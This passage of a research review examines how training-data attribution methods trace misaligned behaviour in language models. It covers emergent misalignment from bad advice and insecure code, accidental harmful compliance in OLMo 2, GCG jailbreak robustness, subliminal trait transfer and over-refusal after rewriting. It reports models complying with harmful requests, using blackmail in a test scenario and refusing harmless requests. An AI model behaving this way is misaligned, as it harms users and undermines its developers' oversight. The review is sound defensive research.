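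Training on 1% of the data had little effect, mainly because the training was so short, not because of which examples were used. Fifty-nine examples fill only four batches, and the learning rate normally takes ten steps to reach its full value. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to keep the amount of training constant, the 59 with the highest scores produced most of the misalignment that the full dataset did, while the 59 with the lowest scores produced hardly any.

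The scores may partly measure how well an example teaches bad career advice. A model trained on the lowest-scoring fifth gave bad answers to slightly under 80% of career questions, compared with about 95% for a model trained on all the examples. So the low-scoring examples taught the narrow task less thoroughly, and their effect also spread less to other subjects.

### Harmful examples and influential examples

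WildGuard labels all the bad advice unsafe, but it also assigns each example a probability, so Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by these probabilities as an alternative to the influence scores. This ranking did fairly well on the ten bins, showing a similar but mostly weaker trend. It did worst when the task was to lower misalignment by deleting examples. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had calibrated WildGuard to compare pieces of bad advice with each other, so a better judge of harmfulness might close some of the gap. They also selected data by a language model's ratings of qualities such as wrongness and overconfidence, which changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by EK-FAC did.

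A fairer test of a classifier uses a dataset in which only some of the examples are bad. Paulo and colleagues mixed bad and good advice in equal parts and measured how well each ranking separated the two, using the AUC, the probability that a random bad example ranks above a random good one. WildGuard scored 0.9998 and EK-FAC 0.9171. Every example in WildGuard's top fifth was bad advice, compared with 96% of EK-FAC's. Deleting EK-FAC's top fifth still lowered the misalignment rate slightly more than deleting WildGuard's, even though it left more bad advice in the dataset.

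The difference between the two methods on the mixture was too small to matter much in practice. The comparison matters mainly for how researchers evaluate attribution. Many tests involve planting bad data and counting how much of it a method retrieves. WildGuard is almost perfect by that measure and EK-FAC is clearly worse, but EK-FAC does better when the methods are judged by what happens after retraining.

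### Nobody predicted the size of the effect

Paulo and colleagues used the scores only to rank examples. An influence score predicts a change in their smooth substitute for the misalignment rate, but they did not convert that prediction into percentage points and compare it with the measured change. Gradient similarity could not provide such a prediction once they had rescaled the gradients.

The retraining results still give a rough idea of how accurate a straight-line (first-order) prediction would be. If fine-tuning had reached a minimum, the influence scores of all the examples would add up to zero. The first-order estimate would then predict that the rate stays the same on average when a random fifth of the examples is removed, falls when the highest-scoring examples are removed and rises when the lowest-scoring ones are removed. The retraining results matched all three predictions.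 But the same estimate would also predict no change from removing all 5,900 examples, when the rate would actually drop from 45% to under 5%.

Dividing the 40 points equally among the examples does no better. Removing a random fifth of them should then lower the misalignment rate by eight points, but it had almost no effect. The rate evidently stays nearly level as random examples are removed, then drops sharply once only about a twentieth of the dataset is left. A slope measured on the full dataset cannot show that drop.

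### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

Kowal and colleagues show how the wording of an answer can distort an ordinary influence score, using a model's answer to a question about revenge. The answer recommended buying a weapon and mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. The researchers grouped the training data with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations (its internal numbers) into features that people can often interpret. The ordinary score ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking as the most influential.

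Their alternative, Concept Influence, uses the same formula but measures behaviour with φ = vᵀa, where v is the direction for a trait such as "evil" and a is the list of activations. With this measure, the most influential groups for the same answer about revenge were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Concept Influence is still a first-order perturbation, because it estimates how much the activation along v would change if an example counted slightly less. Kowal and colleagues then simplify it in stages until no perturbation remains:

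1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. The score becomes an inner product of two gradients, ∇φᵀ∇Lₖ, which describes the effect of a single training step on example k.
2. Write both gradients in terms of the activations. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, for the test prompt or for the training example. The score is then vᵀ J_test J_trainᵀ ∇ₐLₖ, where ∇ₐ is the gradient with respect to the activations.
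3. Replace the product of the two J matrices with the identity matrix, which leaves vᵀ∇ₐLₖ. The test prompt has now dropped out.
4. Replace ∇ₐLₖ with the difference between the activations for the training answer and those for the answer the model would give by itself. The result is a method called Projection Difference.
5. Leave out the model's own answer. The score is now vᵀa for the training example, which Kowal and colleagues call the Vector Filter.

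They describe the last two methods as "first-order approximations" of Concept Influence, but neither method gives a first-order prediction of the effect of changing an example's weight in the training data. From step 3 onwards, the formula leaves out how learning from one text changes the response to another. Step 4 assumes a rough proportionality without deriving it. After step 5, the score is the same whether or not training on the example changes anything, so a text the model could already have written may score highly.

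What the simplifications gain is speed, as these times for 1,000 training examples show.

| Method | What it uses | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | Gradients and curvature | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Gradients and curvature | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | Activations for two answers | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | Activations for one answer | 57 seconds |

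The times for the first two methods exclude the fitting of the curvature.

Kowal and colleagues tested all four methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using datasets of extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, retrained the models on what remained after filtering, and had a language model score the answers for "evil" or sycophancy from 0 to 100. For "evil" in Qwen, Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The activation methods also did well on opinions and medical advice, which are close in subject to the test questions. On the arithmetic data, which is further from the test questions, the Vector Filter sometimes completely failed to find the harmful examples. This is a serious limitation for emergent misalignment, where the data and the behaviour often differ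 in subject.

In the most striking result, Kowal and colleagues report that Qwen scored only about 1% for "evil" after training on the whole insecure-code dataset, but about 10% after training on a subset chosen by influence. A developer who tested only the model trained on the full dataset might have concluded that the data was safe. However, half of the full dataset was secure code, so a method that just picked out the insecure half would also have raised the score. The result shows that harmless examples can mask the effect of harmful ones, but it is weaker evidence that some insecure programs are much worse than others. Llama did not become misaligned when trained on this dataset.

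The rankings from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions correlated at only about 0.4 on three of the four datasets, although both could be used to change the model's behaviour. As in the regression examples, different lists of "responsible" points can have similar effects.

Kowal and colleagues also filtered a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a test of conversational ability from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the Vector Filter rated safest produced the same ability with an "evil" score of 0.8, a difference of just 1.5 points on a scale of 100. The Vector Filter is the crudest of the methods, but it did best on this dataset, where a few per cent of the texts are openly toxic.

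Comparing activations can also identify text that has an effect when added to training data. Vetter and colleagues ranked their million web documents by how strongly each activated the misaligned features, without using gradients. Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time after training on artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the top documents, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents. The artificial format therefore had some effect by itself, but the ranking increased it.

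### Harmful compliance that nobody planted

In Goodfire's report on probes, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a fault that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B during preference training. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

The fault appeared when a harmful request came with a formatting instruction. Asked for a message spreading lies about a competitor, the model always refused, both before and after preference training. When the request added a 50-word limit, the model still always refused before preference training but complied in 95% of attempts afterwards. OLMo 2 32B had the same fault to a greater degree.

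Xiao and Aranguri looked for the cause among about 378,000 training pairs:

1. They generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 for which only the later model complied, and only when the request included a formatting instruction.
2. They ran both models' answers to each request through the earlier model, averaged the activations over the tokens, and subtracted one average from the other. The mean of these differences over the 150 requests is the probe, a direction that represents the change in behaviour.
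3. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one.
4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe.

The method compares activations and does not estimate how changing the weight of training data would affect the model. The causal evidence comes from interventions. Pushing the earlier model's activations along the probe direction made it comply with harmful requests, but only when the requests included a formatting instruction. The researchers then repeated preference training on edited data and tested the new models on 120 requests from real conversations.

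Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, 8% of the data, reduced harmful responses by 63%. The reduction was smaller when the same number of pairs were chosen at random, by a language model's toxicity ratings, or by LESS, a first-order method that compares gradients without the Hessian. For the smallest removal, however, the toxicity ratings and LESS both did better than the probe. The probe cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the ratings. LESS may have been at a disadvantage because it took its gradients from a LoRA model trained on 5% of the pairs rather than from the run that produced the fault.

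Most of the top-ranked pairs contain a crude or sexual request with detailed instructions, an accepted answer that complies and a rejected answer that refuses. The developers had taken the answers from 20 language models, had GPT-4o grade them, and accepted the one with the highest grade, so GPT-4o evidently gave the compliant answers higher grades in these cases. Unlike the career advice, this data closely resembles the behaviour it caused, which is probably why comparing activations worked so well.

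Two other interventions had larger effects. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 78% and slightly lowered mathematics performance. Swapping trains the model against the behaviour, so it is more like changing a data weight from 1 to −1 than to 0. Deleting every pair that included an answer from any of four suspect language models reduced harmful responses by 84%. If the 20 models supplied answers equally often, this removed about 37% of the data, so the result is not comparable with the 63% reduction. Each ranking method also identified a different set of four models, and 84% was the best result among these sets.

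Of all the studies here, this one came closest to removing a behaviour, but more than a third of the harmful responses remained after the simple deletion. The repaired models also refused slightly more harmless requests. The problem extends beyond OLMo 2, since Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* found that preference training on two other public datasets also made models less robust to certain harmful requests. But this success does not show that attribution works in general, because for most of the OLMo 3 behaviours in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, no attribution method beat removing data at random.

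### Filtering almost a million examples

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested gradient similarity at a larger scale. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can weaken a model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make it comply with harmful requests. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of 43,469 unsafe answers. They only needed to rank the examples, so they left out the curvature, and they used gradients from only the last four blocks of a small model. The scoring took about an hour on eight processors.

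They then removed the top 20%, fine-tuned four models and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three runs.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a language model's ratings | 20% removed by gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
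| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

Gradient similarity did best every time, although most attacks that had worked before still worked. Random removal accounts for two of the 4.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but for Qwen the improvement is larger when measured against random removal, at 15 points instead of 10.7. The gains were smaller on a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over a conversation.

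Deleting more data sometimes made the results worse. For Llama 3.2 1B, removing 5%, 10% and 20% of the data lowered the success rate to 35.0%, 33.7% and 30.3%, but removing 40% brought it back up to 39.0%. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a filter eventually starts to delete examples that support safety.

The content of the deleted examples does not explain the result. They included about 40% of two collections intended for safety training, and one deleted example was a plain refusal of an illegal request. Failed attempts to run Python code and simple arithmetic word problems were also more common among the deleted examples than elsewhere. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns only suggestive because they did not retrain with just one type of example removed.

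### Using scores from another model

Paulo and colleagues repeated their experiment with ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families. All of them became misaligned after training on the bad advice, and in every case removing the highest-scoring fifth of the data left less misalignment than removing the lowest-scoring fifth.

The examples that scored as important were only partly the same from model to model. Scores for the same model, computed from training runs with different random seeds, had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and it was negative for some pairs of models on career and educational advice. Training randomness alone cannot explain the differences between models.

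Retraining confirmed that the scores partly transfer between models. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with scores from Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B, the misalignment rate generally moved in the expected direction, but less than with OLMo's own scores. Filtering for Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B also generally worked best with each model's own scores. Scores did not clearly transfer better within a model family, and they could transfer well from one model to another but poorly in the opposite direction.

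Reddy and colleagues found that scores from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters also improved Llama and OLMo models, which seems more favourable. But they were looking for data that weakens safety in general, and they did not compare these scores with ones computed on the Llama and OLMo models themselves. Transfer was much less reliable for emergent misalignment. They took models that others had fine-tuned on insecure code and checked whether the gradients of the models' harmful answers matched the gradients of insecure programs better than those of secure programs.

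For a Mistral model, the AUC was 0.865 with its own harmful answers and 0.832 with those of a Qwen model. For the Qwen model, it was 0.604 with its own answers but 0.247 with Mistral's, so secure programs outscored insecure ones in about three of four pairs. Before fine-tuning on insecure code, the AUC was 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The experiment tested only the ranking, without retraining, and the secure programs were not in the models' fine-tuning data. Even so, it suggests that a developer tracing emergent misalignment should compute the scores on the misaligned model itself.

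## Why can a behaviour survive the removal of its apparent sources?

Deleting the highest-scoring examples weakened the misbehaviour in most of the experiments described so far. But in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) studied seven behaviours and found only one for which deleting selected examples clearly worked better than deleting the same number at random.

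They started from OLMo 3 7B as it was after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. They fine-tuned this model, using a LoRA adapter 64 columns wide, on about 25,000 examples. These were a 1% sample of the data that OLMo's developers had used to turn the model into an assistant. Rosser and Lee then chose behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning:

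- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese government
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests

Most of these behaviours are harmless, but a developer would face the same problem with an unwanted trait that a model had picked up from ordinary data. Rosser and Lee scored every example with four methods: EK-FAC, a comparison of activations, a probe and a language-model judge. The probe was a classifier trained to recognise each behaviour from a model's activations, and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read the examples directly. For each method and behaviour, they deleted the top-scoring 10% or 25% of the examples, fine-tuned the mid-trained model again and rated its answers to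 100 questions.

Deleting the examples that the probe or the judge had picked out made refusal less common. For the other behaviours, targeted deletion generally did no better than random deletion. In one run, deleting the probe's picks greatly reduced references to ethical frameworks, but that model also scored like the mid-trained one on every other behaviour, so the run had probably failed to turn it into an assistant.

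The phrase "your feelings are valid" is the most surprising case. Fewer than 50 of the 25,000 examples (0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet deleting 2,500 examples did not make the model use the phrase any less.

A poor ranking could explain these failures, but Rosser and Lee also ran a test that needed no ranking. They removed the double asterisks that mark bold text from the training data, and the retrained model used bold in as many of its answers as before. A search for two characters would hardly miss any bold text. This odd result needs repeating, because the questions and the prompt format could affect how often the starting model uses bold anyway.

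Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned the mid-trained model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the behaviours still appeared, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker than after training on the full sample, and refusal did not increase. When they added the top 25% of the examples for refusal to the coding data, refusal rose to a higher level than in the model trained without the top 10%. Those examples can therefore produce refusal, but any large set of ordinary conversations might contain enough refusals to do the same. A comparison with 25% chosen at random would show whether the ranking mattered.

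### A control with a known source

Rosser and Lee tested whether their methods could find harmful data by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Fine-tuning on this mixture causes emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the harmless half alone does not. For each method, they deleted the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

| Examples deleted | Financial advice among the 6,000 deleted | Misalignment rate |
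|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| All the financial advice | 6,000 | 0% |

The probe and the judge can evidently find a compact source when one exists, so their failure on the ordinary behaviours is more informative. But this test is easy, because the harmful examples make up half the data and differ in subject from the rest.

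The zero in the judge's row should also be read with caution, because 163 pieces of financial advice remained in the data. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on recipes, 10% to 30% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. Harmless recipes could suppress misalignment on ordinary questions, but it reappeared when a prompt contained cues related to the harmful recipes. Rosser and Lee's mixture was only 2.7% harmful after filtering, and nobody knows whether that is enough for the same effect.

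EK-FAC did only 1.8 points better than random deletion. Each rate comes from about 800 answers, so sampling error alone could easily produce that gap. EK-FAC also deleted slightly more of the harmful advice than the activation method did, yet left twice as much misalignment. Either some pieces of advice matter much more than others, or chance differences between training runs are large.

EK-FAC looked better in the study of bad career advice, partly because the comparison there was less demanding. All 5,900 examples were bad, so no filter could leave a harmless dataset, and EK-FAC beat random deletion by only about five points. But EK-FAC also separated good from bad less well in Rosser and Lee's mixture. Paulo and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.917 on their own half-good, half-bad mixture. If the scores for good and bad advice were normally distributed with the same spread, deleting the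 highest-scoring half would remove about 84% of the bad advice. Rosser and Lee's version removed 71%.

The choice of φ may account for some of this. Paulo and colleagues contrasted misaligned answers with aligned answers to the same question, whereas Rosser and Lee report no such contrast. Without that contrast, a harmless conversation can score highly just because it makes the model better at writing fluent replies, since the misaligned answers are fluent too. The amount deleted also matters, because a method that deletes half of the data has to rank the middle of the list correctly, where harmful and harmless examples are hardest to tell apart. Paulo and colleagues deleted only a fifth. They also averaged over 12 training runs, which makes a small advantage easier to see. Neither team varied all these choices one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

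### How saturation defeats a straight line

A behaviour is saturated when much less data than the model received would have been enough to produce it. The following formula is an illustration and does not come from any experiment. Let p be the share of the harmful data that the developer keeps, and suppose that

misalignment rate = 0.45p² / (p² + 0.0004).

| Share kept, p | Misalignment rate | First-order prediction |
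|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 0.8 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 0.2 | 44.6% | 45.0% |
| 0.05 | 38.8% | 44.9% |
| 0.02 | 22.5% | 44.9% |
| 0.01 | 9.0% | 44.9% |
| 0 | 0% | 44.9% |

At p = 1, the slope of this curve is 0.00036. A straight line with that slope predicts that removing all the harmful data would lower the rate by 0.04 percentage points, but the true fall is 45 points. Adding the second-order term raises the prediction only to 0.09 points. The derivative is correct, but it describes the curve near p = 1, where it is almost flat, and the steep part lies below p = 0.05. A developer who deleted 80% of the harmful data and retrained would see hardly any improvement, and might wrongly conclude that the data was harmless.

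Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* makes the same point about attribution in general. Attribution usually simulates removing a small amount of data. That works if a behaviour needs a few particular examples, but not if any large enough subset can produce it.

A ranking can still be informative in a saturated model. Suppose half of the harmful examples have a strength of 1.5 and the other half 0.5, and let p be the share of the total strength that the developer keeps. Each example's influence score is the slope at p = 1 multiplied by its share of the total strength. Saturation shrinks all the scores by the same large factor, so the strong examples still score three times as high as the weak ones.

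Deleting a fifth of the examples, all strong, lowers p to 0.7 and leaves the rate at 45.0%. But training on only 2% of the examples gives a rate of 31% if they are all strong and 9% if they are all weak. The difference between strong and weak examples shows only when there is little data, which fits the finding that the choice of career advice mattered far more in small training sets than in large ones.

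The ranking can fail if the scores are so small that errors in the gradients or the curvature are larger than the differences between examples. It can also fail if an example's strength depends on what else is in the dataset, whereas the illustration gives each example a fixed strength.

The formula also oversimplifies real data. In the formula, deleting harmful examples never raises the misalignment rate, but deleting the lowest-scoring fifth of the career advice raised it. The formula ignores harmless data too. It gives a rate of 29% when 163 of 6,000 harmful examples remain, whereas Rosser and Lee measured 0%, presumably because 5,837 harmless conversations remained alongside them. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misalignment in a model already trained on insecure code.

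### Redundant, thinly spread or already present

Saturation describes the shape of the curve but doesn't explain why so little data is enough. One possible reason is that the data is redundant, with many examples openly showing the same behaviour. Another is that the behaviour comes from weak features that nearly every example shares, such as a sympathetic tone or a certain way of reasoning. Or the model may have acquired the behaviour before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning only makes it more likely to appear.

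Redundancy explains little of what Rosser and Lee found. If a behaviour came only from open examples of it, a model trained on data without them would not show it. Coding problems are unlikely to contain balanced political discussion, yet the model trained on them presented both sides of a question. The feelings phrase has too few open examples for redundancy to protect it when 2,500 training examples are deleted, unless the methods ranked nearly all of the open ones low.

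If a behaviour comes from small contributions across the whole dataset, how much data is deleted should matter much more than which data. Rosser and Lee tested this for the habit of presenting both sides by deleting increasing amounts of data, either in the order chosen by the judge or in random order. The behaviour declined at about the same pace either way. This is consistent with many small contributions, but also with a behaviour that appears whenever a model has had enough training of almost any kind to act as an assistant.

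Broad traits are hard to filter out even when researchers have planted them. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) added an undesirable trait to a small part of the training data and then tried to prevent the model from learning it. For broad traits, filtering out individual tokens was less reliable than the alternatives, which included changing the reward and steering the model's activations during training.

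The best way to tell whether fine-tuning taught a behaviour or only elicited it is to look for the behaviour in the starting model. This is difficult here because the starting model, a mid-trained OLMo, often produces responses that drift away from the question. Only 14.5% of its responses were usable as answers from an assistant, compared with 49% after Rosser and Lee's fine-tuning. A behaviour may therefore seem rare in the mid-trained model only because so few of its responses are proper answers.

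Rosser and Lee corrected for this in two ways. They started the model's reasoning with the word "Okay", which helps it respond like an assistant, and separately counted only usable answers. Both corrections brought the mid-trained model closer to the fine-tuned one on every behaviour except refusal, which did not increase with "Okay". The gap closed completely for some behaviours but remained for bold formatting, refusal and validating feelings, the same three that were weaker after training on coding problems.

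They also took responses from the published OLMo assistant that showed a behaviour, cut them off just before the behaviour appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue. For most behaviours, the mid-trained model continued much as the assistant had. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, so these are the best candidates for behaviours that fine-tuning taught.

The mid-training data helps to explain this pattern, because it already contained Tulu 3, which OLMo's developers later reused in the fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee therefore repeated some of the experiments on the model from before mid-training. Deletion then worked somewhat better, especially for the feelings phrase when they removed 10% of the data, as one would expect if mid-training had supplied part of the behaviour. However, they tested only two behaviours this way and had to train for four times as long, so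 mid-training was not the only difference.

Emergent misalignment also looks partly elicited. Wang and colleagues produced it in OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and received a higher reward for inaccurate ones. A reward is a single number, so it gives the model no text to imitate. They suggest that the training may therefore draw on a representation the model already had. They also saw signs of this when some misaligned models occasionally mentioned playing a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

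The most convincing explanation for most of the OLMo behaviours is elicitation, in which fine-tuning brings out behaviour the model first learned from texts in earlier training. Deleting fine-tuning examples could then remove the behaviour only by preventing the model from becoming an assistant, as probably happened in the failed probe run. Refusal was easier to filter because the starting model lacked it and the examples that teach it are easy to recognise.

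None of the explanations fully fits the feelings phrase. The starting model seems to lack the habit and few examples contain it, yet deleting examples did not remove it. Perhaps many examples contain milder reassurance that teaches the same habit, but Rosser and Lee did not test this.

The experiments are also small. A narrow adapter trained on 1% of the data may mostly bring out what the model can already do, whereas full fine-tuning could teach the same behaviours more firmly. The published assistant gave usable answers 98% of the time, twice as often as Rosser and Lee's version. Full-scale training could make deletion more effective, because more of the behaviour would come from fine-tuning, or less effective, because there would be about 100 times as many examples of everything. With only 100 questions per behaviour, small effects of deletion would be hard to detect.

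### Traits hidden in numbers

An extreme form of the thinly spread effect is subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues discovered it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
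2. Discard every response that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names the teacher's animal much more often than before, although the training data contains no visible reference to it. A judge that reads each example for harmful or relevant content would find nothing to delete. The effect isn't limited to numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), models picked up a preference from faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference.

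The signal seems to be concentrated in a few tokens of each example. Earlier work traced it to divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared how probable each token was with and without a preference for owls, and found that the five most affected tokens in a sequence accounted for about 67% of the total difference. Masking the divergence tokens during training weakens the transfer. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes methods that pick out the subliminal part of an otherwise harmless dataset. So a signal that no reader would notice may be detectable from a model's probabilities or activations.

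Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning is fragile. A Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% after training, with an adapter 32 columns wide, on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. When they removed the standard opening instruction, "You are Qwen", from the test, the figure fell to 12.9%. Much narrower or wider adapters transferred the preference less well, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. They found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

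Subliminal learning is therefore good evidence that deleting suspicious content does not always remove a trait, but it probably does not explain the OLMo results. It works most reliably when teacher and student are the same model, and the evidence for transfer between different models is mixed. The responses in OLMo's fine-tuning data came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which belong to other model families. There is also stronger evidence that most of the behaviours were present before fine-tuning, so a hidden signal is not needed to explain them.

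### Replacing a response instead of deleting it

Google DeepMind's experiments show that a behaviour can depend on particular examples and still survive their deletion. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data, and varied which model had written the responses. With responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it used blackmail in a contrived test scenario. With OLMo's original responses, it rarely did either. The prompts and starting model were the same, so the responses must have caused the difference.

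They then looked at the 734 prompts for which a response mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses to these prompts and OLMo's to all the others was enough to produce the confusion about the year, and swapping the two models' responses removed it. But when they deleted the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's responses to the rest, the confusion hardly changed. The 540 prompts that involved role-play had a similar effect on blackmail.

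After some responses are deleted, the model learns how to treat dates from the remaining ones, which come from a model with the same confusion. Replacing responses instead shows it a different way to respond. The researchers call these results preliminary, and they do not know which features of the remaining responses pass on the behaviour. Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started training from different parameters.

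Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested replacement on training examples chosen by influence score. They studied abstention, which is declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. They used EK-FAC to score the fine-tuning data of four models and selected the highest-scoring 2.5% of examples and the lowest-scoring 2.5%. They deleted each set, doubled its weight, or rewrote its responses while keeping the prompts, and compared the results with those of making the same changes to random examples.

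Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting the responses so that they abstained worked much better, measured by the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
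|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting the same examples to give confident answers made the models abstain less. The scores were therefore informative, although deleting the examples had not shown this. In the smallest model, rewriting examples chosen by influence also had larger and longer-lasting effects than rewriting those chosen by TRAK, gradient similarity or a probe. The probe tended to pick examples that already contained abstentions, which left little to change.

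A first-order estimate suggests why rewriting is more powerful. Replacing a response lowers the weight of the old example from 1 to 0 and raises the weight of a new one from 0 to 1, so

estimated effect of rewriting = score of the new response − score of the old response.

After training, the model usually predicts the original response well, so that response's gradient is small. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.95, the gap between prediction and outcome is 0.05. If the rewritten response has a different token there, with a probability of 0.01, the gap is 0.99, about 20 times larger. Luo and colleagues recomputed the scores for the rewritten responses, keeping the model and the curvature fixed. The scores rose sharply, and examples that had counted against abstention now counted in favour of it. Luo and colleagues do not treat the new scores as a forecast of what retraining will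 do, because the calculation describes the effect of a small change and rewriting is a large one.

Rewriting examples can change a behaviour, but it is weak evidence of where the behaviour came from, because the change includes the effect of new text that was never in the training data. The comparison with random examples shows that the selected prompts are good places to intervene, but not that their original responses caused the behaviour. In three of the four models, rewriting the lowest-scoring examples increased abstention most, although their scores indicated that they worked against abstention. Rewriting also requires a clear idea of a better response, which is easy for abstention but harder for something like a political lean.

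Luo and colleagues repeated the test on how OLMo 2 7B refuses harmful requests. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples as refusals raised the model's score on harmful jailbreak prompts from 0.792 to 0.880, whereas deleting them left it at 0.784. But the rewritten data also made the model refuse too much. Its score on XSTest, which measures whether a model still answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, fell from 0.516 to 0.252, while rewriting random examples barely changed the score.

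## How can an attribution be checked before anyone acts on it?

Acting on a wrong attribution can waste good data and leave the real source in place. When the suspect examples come from a fine-tuning set, a developer can catch most of these mistakes by retraining. The table lists six checks, roughly in order of increasing effort. The run counts assume 12 runs per condition, as in Paulo and colleagues' career-advice experiments.

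| Check | Additional runs | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the flagged examples | 1 | The predicted effect does not occur |
| Remove the same number at random | 1 | Losing any data would have had this effect |
| Repeat both with more seeds | 22 | The difference was luck |
| Remove a different amount | 24 per amount | The result depends on one cut-off |
| Add the flagged examples, or a random set, to clean data | 24, plus a clean dataset | Redundant data hid the effect of removal |
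| Trace a planted source in a mixture | 36, plus a clean dataset and new scores | The method cannot find this kind of source |

Deleting the flagged examples and retraining can be badly misleading unless the result is compared with deleting random examples. In Rosser and Lee's mixture of financial advice and harmless conversations, deleting the examples flagged by EK-FAC lowered misalignment by 6.5 points, but deleting random ones lowered it by 4.8 points. The random examples should also match the flagged ones in length, and both models should train for the same number of steps.

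A developer who tests a group of training examples only by removing it, or only by adding it, could wrongly rule out a group that contributes to the harmful behaviour. Removal changes nothing if the remaining data has the same effect, and a group added on its own does nothing if it works only together with other data.

The mixture test evaluates the attribution method rather than the particular list of suspect examples. Paulo and colleagues found that training on a random fifth of their mixture, which was half good advice and half bad, made a model misaligned. Training on the fifth with the lowest EK-FAC scores did not, although about 4% of that fifth was bad advice. Success with a planted source is only modest evidence that the method will find an unplanned one, which may be spread more thinly through the training data.

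All six checks use the same questions and the same judge, so they cannot reveal a fault in either. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared their judge with a second language model, and the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.9. They also computed influence from one type of question at a time, such as everyday advice or safety. These rankings still predicted misalignment on the other types, so the influence scores were not just fitting a few particular questions.

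### How many models does a five-point effect need?

Each model in the career-advice experiments gave 440 answers. If the answers are independent and 45% are misaligned, the standard error of one model's rate is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 440) = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points.

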